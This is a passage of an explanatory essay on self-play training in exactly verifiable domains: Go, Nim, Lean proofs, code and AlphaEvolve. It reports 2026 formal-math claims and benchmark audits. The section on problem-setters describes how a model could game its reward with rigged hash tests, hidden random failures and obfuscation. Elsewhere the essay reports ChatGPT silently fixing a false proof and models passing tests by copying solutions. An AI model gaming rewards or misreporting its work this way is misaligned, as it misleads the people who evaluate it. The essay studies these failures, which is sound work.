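An exact simulator contains the answer to every question about its game, but an agent that trains in it may learn only some of those answers. KataGo, the Go program that Wu trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

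The attacking programs played Go poorly but won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

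KataGo's simulator handled these games correctly. When the ring had no empty points next to it, the simulator removed its stones and later scored the loss. KataGo's estimate of the position was wrong, probably because a self-play program learns mainly from positions that its own games reach. Two copies of KataGo that rarely build such rings have little chance to learn how dangerous they are.

These defeats also affect how much to trust a surprising move. A superhuman program's choice is strong evidence that a move is good, particularly in positions like those it has often played. But it isn't proof, because a program that finds a Move 37 can also rate a doomed group as safe with equal confidence.

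Nim allows a stricter test, because mathematicians have known its complete solution since 1901. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making them all even.

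| Heap size | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Here the first and last counts are odd, so the player to move can win. Taking the whole heap of nine makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train an agent to play Nim. The agent became proficient only on boards with fewer than 10 heaps, although they would have expected such a method to handle 50 or more. On larger boards, the network's suggested moves and its estimates of who was winning were often no better than random guesses. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

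The size of the game can't be the explanation. A game with ten heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 counters has fewer than four billion possible positions, which an ordinary computer could list one by one, while Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰.

Zhou and Riis trace the difficulty to parity, or whether a count is odd or even. A player who can't see one corner of a chessboard can usually still get some idea of who is ahead, but a player who can't see one heap in Nim may have no idea, because the hidden heap can reverse any result. Neural networks usually improve by picking up partial clues, and parity provides none. Self-play makes this worse because early games are full of blunders, so their results often give the network the wrong answer about who was winning. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong answers could reduce a network's learning of parity to guesswork. On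 a large Nim board, the network therefore can't usefully guide the next search, and AlphaZero's training cycle stalls.

Some agents can win at Nim without understanding it in general. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. The players then take turns removing single counters, and the first player takes the last one. An agent can become a champion at this game by memorising that first move. But if only 57 single counters remain beside the heap of two, the winning move is to take just one counter from that heap. To choose correctly in every such position, the agent has to know whether the number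 of single counters is odd or even.

Chess programs have similar gaps. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In a position from one of its games against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network ranked another move higher, and the search failed to find the mate even after examining more than a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional chess program would typically find it almost instantly, because its search depends less on a network's ranking of moves.

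Zhou and Riis's result with Nim shows that exact rules and plenty of practice are not enough for self-play to succeed, because the network also has to be able to learn the patterns that decide the game. They chose Nim because parity is so important in it, so the result doesn't show that self-play will fail in most games.

More varied games, a different network or a different search might correct errors like these, and the answers could be checked inside the program. A few lines of code can confirm the right move in Nim, and playing out the capture shows that KataGo's ring was lost. Failures in a modelled domain are harder to diagnose. If an agent trained in a chemistry simulator recommends a compound that fails in the laboratory, the agent may have missed something it could have learned from the simulator, or the simulator may be wrong about the compound. More training in the same simulator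 can correct only the agent's mistake.

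## Formal mathematics

A few lines of code can confirm the right move in Nim, but experts have usually had to check mathematical proofs line by line, and they can miss errors. A proof assistant is a program that can check a proof instead, if someone writes it in an unambiguous language. Most of the 2026 AI results checked this way rely on a proof assistant named Lean, which makes proving a theorem much like playing a one-player game.

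### How Lean checks a proof

The user begins by writing a statement, for example that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. The user has to prove this, even though it looks obvious, because Lean defines addition by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, and neither is a general rule for adding to a zero on the left.

The state of the game is the list of goals still to prove, with the assumptions available for each. A move is a proof step, which Lean users call a tactic. Here the induction tactic replaces the single goal with two. One is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule. The other is 0 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1, assuming that 0 + *n* = *n*. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + *n*) + 1, and the assumption turns that into *n* + 1. No goals remain, so the proof is finished. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error and the user can try another.

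The tactics in a Lean proof together produce a complete record of it in a much more basic language. Because tactics can be long programs with bugs, a small program called the kernel then checks this record against a fixed set of rules. It accepts or rejects the proof by the same rules whether a person, a neural network or a random guess supplied the steps.

The rule-defined domain here consists only of what follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules, so it doesn't depend on whether numbers exist independently of anyone's axioms, which philosophers dispute. A correct kernel applies those rules without error, just as a correct chess program does with the rules of castling.

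Proof is still harder to learn than Go. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a tactic can contain any expression, including an intermediate result that nobody has thought of before. Every game of Go also ends with a result to learn from, but a proof attempt can fail because the statement is false, the proof is very long or the search went the wrong way, and the failure doesn't indicate which. A program that started with random tactics would hardly ever prove anything interesting.

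### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest relative of AlphaZero in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system. Its network takes the current goals as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search uses both, much as AlphaZero's search uses *p* and *v*.

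Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof first learned from human work. DeepMind trained the network on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users have written together. The original AlphaGo similarly began with records of human games.

The researchers next needed practice problems. People had written far too few in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language and used it to turn about a million of them into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were variants of the same problem, and some changed the original's meaning.

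Unfaithful translations do little harm at this stage. If a problem concerns positive numbers and the translation leaves out the word "positive", the result is a different statement, perhaps a false one, but the agent can still try to prove or disprove it, and the kernel will check either attempt correctly. An agent trained in a chemistry simulator with an error, by contrast, would learn false chemistry.

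AlphaProof then trained by reinforcement learning. It searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and when the kernel accepted one, the network trained on the steps that had worked. Each tactic subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. When a tactic split a goal into several, the search scored the position by the hardest of them, because a proof must solve every goal.

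For the hardest problems, the researchers added a round of training on the problem itself and on variants of it. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. The easier ones gave AlphaProof a curriculum like the one that self-play provides in Go.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem competition for school students. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five of about 600 contestants had solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The comparison with the contestants is loose, because human experts wrote the Lean versions of the problems and the solutions took up to three days of computing, whereas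 students have nine hours in all.

The result extends AlphaZero's method from board games to a domain with an unlimited choice of moves. But Lean's rules are as exact as Go's, so the result provides no evidence about approximate simulators.

### From competitions to research

In 2026 the laboratories turned to questions without known answers. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI tried all ten. Its submissions were ordinary proofs that people had to check by reading, and the company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

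Formal proofs soon became much more common. Writing one used to be "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*), so few mathematicians did it, but models can now often write them. In August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model wrote them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI posted only the results it considered significant, so these numbers don't give a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

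Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that one contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more manuscripts. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

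Several claims about the Millennium Prize Problems came in the same autumn. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. Some of the claims have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | Date (2026) | Formal check | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a force acts on the fluid (OpenAI) | 8 September | Complete Lean proof | The written proof differs from the Lean proof |
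| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean proof of about a million lines | OpenAI had not shared the written proof when the reviewers approved the result |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude) | 20 November | Lean proof of 17 million lines | Nobody has read the whole argument |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Incomplete | A file of numerical data for a key step was missing |

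The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, received the most thorough check. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published only a four-page note and the code rather than a conventional paper. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

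### What the kernel leaves open

Formal mathematics does well on the first two parts of the test for a self-play system. Lean's rules determine exactly how the goals change after each step, and its kernel determines whether a proof is complete. Lean cannot check the remaining part, which is whether the question is the one people care about.

Even the kernel is a program that may have bugs, and a bug could let it accept a false statement. A search that tries millions of proofs might find such a bug by accident, as an agent might learn to win through an error in a chess program. Mathematicians can reduce the risk by checking the same proof with kernels written by different people. They did so for the Riemann hypothesis, and as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains, a wrong step could have survived only if every checker had an unnoticed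 bug.

A more ordinary danger is a Lean statement that differs from what its author meant. The equation *n* − 5 = 0 normally has one solution. But if the author declares *n* to be a natural number, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the equation has six solutions, the numbers from 0 to 5. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that there are six, so somebody has to notice that the formal statement is not the intended question.

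Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the experts had to confirm that a short statement, along with the definitions it depends on, expressed Riemann's conjecture. They could rely on the kernel to check the 17 million lines of proof.

A third kind of mismatch arises when a model translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tried this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* = 0. When they asked it to write that argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code had passed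 might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and does not verify the lemma as written. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

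The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code doesn't undermine the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the researchers take no position on whether the written proof is correct, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters mainly to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas, because the kernel hasn't checked the written proof.

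Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. By their analysis, resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is a serious obstacle to automating the whole task, but less of one for a single famous conjecture, whose meaning experts can settle by reading it.

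Checking a proof does not show whether the theorem is worth having. Lean's kernel would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the same rules as a proof that 0 + *n* = *n*. It also accepts definitions that nothing satisfies. If someone defines a "special" number as one that is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof that all special numbers are prime and a proof that none of them are.

People usually judge which theorems are interesting when they choose the problems. After OpenAI's October release, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of certain questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, Infobae reports. A model that poses its own problems would be closer to self-play than one that works through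 a list, but a laboratory would then need some other way to tell interesting theorems from the endless supply of true but dull ones.

A proof can also be correct without explaining anything. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, and warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would need, and the kernel does not extract those ideas from the 17 million lines of code.

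### The Navier–Stokes problem and real water

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft and weather. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force per unit of mass, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the pressure, friction and outside forces per unit of mass on the right. The second equation means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it, so the fluid is not compressed.

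Mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements would solve the Clay Institute's official problem. Under statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force always stay smooth, in two slightly different settings. Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, flows can break down.

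OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of about 10,000 AI agents that found the argument about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 more hours formalizing it in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, in which infinitely many smooth flows combine to produce a singular one. Their version had needed a force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize.

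The equation itself shows why the force was the difficulty. Anyone can write down a velocity that grows without limit and then move the other terms to one side to work out which force would produce it:

**f** = ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²**u**

Usually this force also grows without limit, so the fluid breaks down only because an infinitely strong force pushes it. In OpenAI's construction, the terms on the right are enormous but cancel almost exactly, as 1,000,003 − 1,000,001 leaves only 2, so the force stays smooth even though the velocity does not.

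The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it spins faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If the speed in a region doubles while its volume falls to an eighth, the kinetic energy there halves, because kinetic energy is proportional to volume and to the square of the speed.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and promised an unhurried review. But the theorem that wins the prize may not be the one mathematicians most want. OpenAI's flow needs an outside force, so it left open whether a fluid can break down by its own motion. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge claimed in November that it can. As of late November, nobody could fully check their result because a data file was missing.

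If both proofs are right, they establish facts about the equations, as Thompson's calculation established a fact about two bishops and a knight, and no measurement of water could refute them. But the equations are also a model of water, and they treat it as a continuous substance that can be divided forever. Water consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres across. A vortex core one centimetre wide would be as narrow as a single molecule after 25 halvings, and the singularity requires it to keep shrinking.

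The assumption of constant density could fail even sooner. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, and water moving at close to that speed can compress noticeably. In a real tank, these equations would therefore stop describing the flow at some finite speed. OpenAI similarly says that the equations break down as a model of the fluid at a singularity, after which one would have to follow the particles individually.

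The proof shows that smooth starting conditions and a smooth force are not enough to keep the model's predictions physically possible. As with Beisbart's cosmologist, though, the evidence against the model's assumptions comes from observing the world. Here that evidence was that fluids consist of molecules, which physicists had known for more than a century.

The proof doesn't answer most questions about water. It shows that at least one such flow exists in the equations, not that similar flows are common in rivers or around wings. It also doesn't make an engineer's simulation of a wing less accurate, because that accuracy depends on how well the simulation matches measurements of air. A proof of statement A wouldn't have helped more. It would have shown that the equations never predict infinite speed without an outside force, but finite predictions can still be wrong.

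Any practical benefit would probably come from understanding the equations better. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said that deeper insight into them could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. OpenAI's 166-page proof has so far offered little such insight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but said it "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Even a much clearer proof would only suggest new models of turbulence, and researchers would still have to test them on moving air and water.

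Experiments had already confirmed the predictions of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, with great accuracy while mathematicians still wanted to know whether the theory was well defined. Five physicists confirmed in November that OpenAI's Lean code addresses that question, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. He thinks the unsolved half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, could matter more to them, because a proof might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

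## Software that can be run and tested

Lean's kernel can confirm that a statement holds for every natural number. Running a program shows only what it returns for one input, but it needs no proof and often takes a fraction of a second. Software has therefore become another domain where language models can train on problems they set themselves.

### What a run settles

Suppose a short Python program counts the different letters in a word. For "banana" it returns 3. A person might wrongly guess 4, but the interpreter, the software that runs the program, could be wrong only by breaking Python's own rules. As with a line of play in chess, no observation of the outside world could overturn the answer.

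Some programs can give different answers each time they run because they use random numbers, the time of day or some feature of the machine. Their output follows from the rules only if these are fixed too. Other programs never finish. People can't tell by waiting whether a program will run forever or just hasn't finished yet, so they set a time limit.

Running a program shows what it does, which may not be what anyone wanted. For example, a program that counts the distinct letters in "Anna" returns 3 if it treats capital and small letters as different, and 2 if it doesn't. Python's rules determine which number a given program returns, but not which one its users need.

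### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to set and solve its own programming puzzles, and used a Python interpreter to check the answers. The model starts each round of training as the proposer. It receives a few of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different, then writes a new program with an input.

The interpreter then runs the program. If the program crashes, returns nothing or uses certain packages that could damage the system, the training software discards the puzzle. It also runs the program a second time and discards the puzzle if the two outputs differ, because a program with random output has no single right answer. A program that flips a fair coin would still pass this check half the time. If the puzzle passes these checks, the interpreter's output becomes the official answer, so nobody has to know it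 in advance.

Next, the same model acts as solver, with one part of the puzzle hidden. There are three kinds of task, shown here with the letter-counting program:

| Task | What the model sees | What it has to produce | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and "banana" | The output, 3 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 3 | Any input that gives 3, such as "cat" | Runs the program on the suggested input |
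| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that fits them | Runs the new program on the inputs, including the hidden ones |

The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *s* is the share of several attempts that succeed, the reward is:

*r* = 1 − *s* when 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 when *s* = 0 or *s* = 1

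If the solver attempts a puzzle eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 when two attempts succeed and 0.25 when six do. The proposer gets no reward for puzzles the solver always or never gets right, because the solver has little to learn from them. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for puzzles the solver almost always fails.

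Finally, the training software adjusts the model's parameters using both rewards, and the next round begins. As the solver improves, puzzles that used to earn high rewards become too easy, so the proposer has to find harder ones. Plaat described the same kind of self-ordering curriculum in board games.

The "zero" in the name refers to the training puzzles. AlphaZero started with random parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues started with versions of Qwen2.5, a language model already trained on a great deal of human text and code. Their main coding model, with seven billion parameters, raised its average score on three programming benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. The best comparable model trained on human-selected programming problems scored 61.3%, but the small difference means little because that model started from a different version of Qwen. The coding model also improved at mathematics,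 which it had not practised.

The method worked better with larger models. Average scores across programming and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with fourteen billion. But when Zhao and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1, self-set puzzles added 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 added by an existing method that uses human-selected mathematics problems.

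### Breaking and repairing real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object to Absolute Zero on the grounds that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of the language and still know little about how people build large programs. They instead gave a model real software projects and trained it both to insert bugs and to fix them.

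As bug-injector, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests and writes a change that breaks something. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug. The training software then checks that enough tests pass on the original code, that enough of those fail once the bug is in place, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. It also restores each altered file on its own to see whether any failing test then passes. If none does, that file had nothing to do with the bug, and the software rejects the whole attempt.

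When the same model acts as the repairer, it receives the broken project and the tests that the injector removed, which specify what the repaired code must do. It gets no description of the bug in ordinary language. Before marking a repair, the software restores the original test files, so the model gains nothing by editing them. The software also deletes the project's history, where the model could look up the correct code. A failed repair can become a new problem that contains both the original bug and the model's own mistake.

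The repairer receives 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The injector receives −1 for a bug that fails the checks and −0.8 for one that the repairer always or never fixes. For any other bug, it receives 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the repairer's attempts that succeed, so a bug fixed in one attempt out of eight gives the injector a reward of 0.775.

Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of problems from real software projects. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on the first and 7.8 on the second. Throughout training it outperformed a model that practised on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, a kind of instruction the repairer had not seen during self-play.

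In further experiments, training only on a fixed stock of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than letting the model keep inventing new ones. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the injector for bugs, it drifted towards trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The model learned more when they told the injector to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when the injector also undid old improvements from the project's history. Rewarding the injector for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference.

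### A problem-setter that teaches nothing

In Go, a player can win only by playing well, so a stronger opponent gives the learner better practice. A stronger problem-setter does not necessarily help a solver. Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable problem-setter can always collect its reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

When the training software estimates difficulty from eight attempts, the injector's best target is a problem that the solver gets right about 20% of the time. If the injector is allowed to write the tests, it can write one that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does.

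Requiring tests to give consistent results doesn't solve the problem. The injector can write a test that hashes the submitted code and passes only if the hash falls in the lowest fifth of its range. The same code always gets the same result, but that result doesn't depend on whether the code works. If the rules also require the original program to pass, the injector can add an exception for it. Even if the injector can't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

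A problem-setter with less freedom can do something similar with legitimate problems. It might set only long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. It could also chain tasks together. A solver that gets each task right 80% of the time will complete a chain of seven about 21% of the time. The problems stay at the rewarded difficulty but cover a tiny part of what the solver should learn. Wei and colleagues point out that the problem-setter in Absolute Zero could use this strategy too.

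These strategies are theoretical, and a model that doesn't understand how its training works might never discover them. But the drift towards one-line bugs shows that an injector can narrow its range without them. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the problems on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. More self-play reliably made AlphaZero stronger, but the advice here is to stop well before the injector has fully exploited the rules.

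Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in fields where software can check the answers. In one example they give of training without such a check, two mathematics models trained repeatedly on answers they had selected themselves. Their average scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors that had built up in the training answers. An interpreter would keep such errors out of a deduction puzzle, but it can't ensure that the puzzle is worth solving.

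### Tests and what people want

Programmers rarely have a complete definition of what a program should do. They write tests that each compare the program's behaviour with one expected result. A test suite for the letter-counting program might contain "banana" and "cat" but no word with a capital letter. Two programs that disagree about "Anna" could both pass.

SWE-bench Verified shows how far even carefully selected tests can depart from their purpose. Each problem pairs a reported fault in an open-source project with the tests that accompanied the human fix. The model gets the report but not the tests, and succeeds only if all of them pass. To build the set in 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. They looked for vague descriptions, unfair tests, and tests that could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version.

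Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

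In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the reported fault and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. One human fix had corrected three separate faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.

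Models sometimes passed such tests anyway because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One required a parameter with a particular name, which the model recalled from the project's published release notes. The tests ran correctly in these cases, but passing them depended partly on memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate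 of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had by then reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests check too little and let an incomplete fix through. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. Another likely reason is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. Wei and colleagues had deleted those histories during training to prevent such copying.

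These faults make the absolute scores from the self-play experiment hard to interpret. They weaken its main comparison less, because both models started from the same parameters and were scored on the same tests.

### Hardware and the outside world

The rules of a programming language also don't specify how long a program takes to run. Two computers can run the same code and return the same answer, but one may take twice as long because its chip is slower or it is running other programs at the same time. A claim that one program is faster than another is therefore a claim about physical machines. Engineers can often test it by timing both programs, but they may have to repeat the test when the hardware changes.

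Many programs act on things outside the computer. The code that runs a greenhouse determines exactly when to send the command to open a vent, but not whether the vent sticks or how quickly the air cools. Programmers commonly test such code with a stand-in, a small program that returns prepared replies in place of the real equipment. Even a ten-line stand-in is a simulator of a modelled domain, so code that passes every test with it can still fail in a real greenhouse.

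### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, has produced results on both sides of this boundary. It searches for better programs but does not use self-play, because people choose the problems. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any candidate (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Language models propose changes to the code, the function scores the results, and the system stores promising programs to build on in later proposals.

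AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48 and works for complex as well as ordinary numbers. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and the procedure applied repeatedly, which compounds the reduction. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

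The search worked with decimal numbers that almost solved the problem. The scoring function rounded each one to the nearest whole or half number so that the final procedure would be exact. Anyone can then check the procedure by algebra. Each of the 16 entries in the answer must contain the right products of entries from the two original matrices and no others. There are 256 possible products for each entry, which makes 4,096 coefficients to check, and each must exactly equal the required 0 or 1. If they all do, the procedure is correct for every pair of matrices, not just the pairs someone has tested.

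The record covers only methods that can be applied to blocks within larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues note that people already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those can't be used this way. Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, since the computer also has to do additions and move data.

Google used AlphaEvolve to look for a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit its AI chips, and the system timed each candidate rule on real chips. The search used half of the matrix sizes that engineers had collected, with the other half reserved for a final test. The resulting rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

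Google could not try out thousands of scheduling rules on its working data centres in the same way. Its scheduler assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processing power and memory. Poor choices leave machines with plenty of one and none of the other, so the remainder goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the suitable machines, and the one it found is very short:

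score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On one with 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.8 and 0.1, and the score is about −9. The scheduler picks the first machine because its score is higher. The job would have left the second with 144 gigabytes of free memory but only one free processor.

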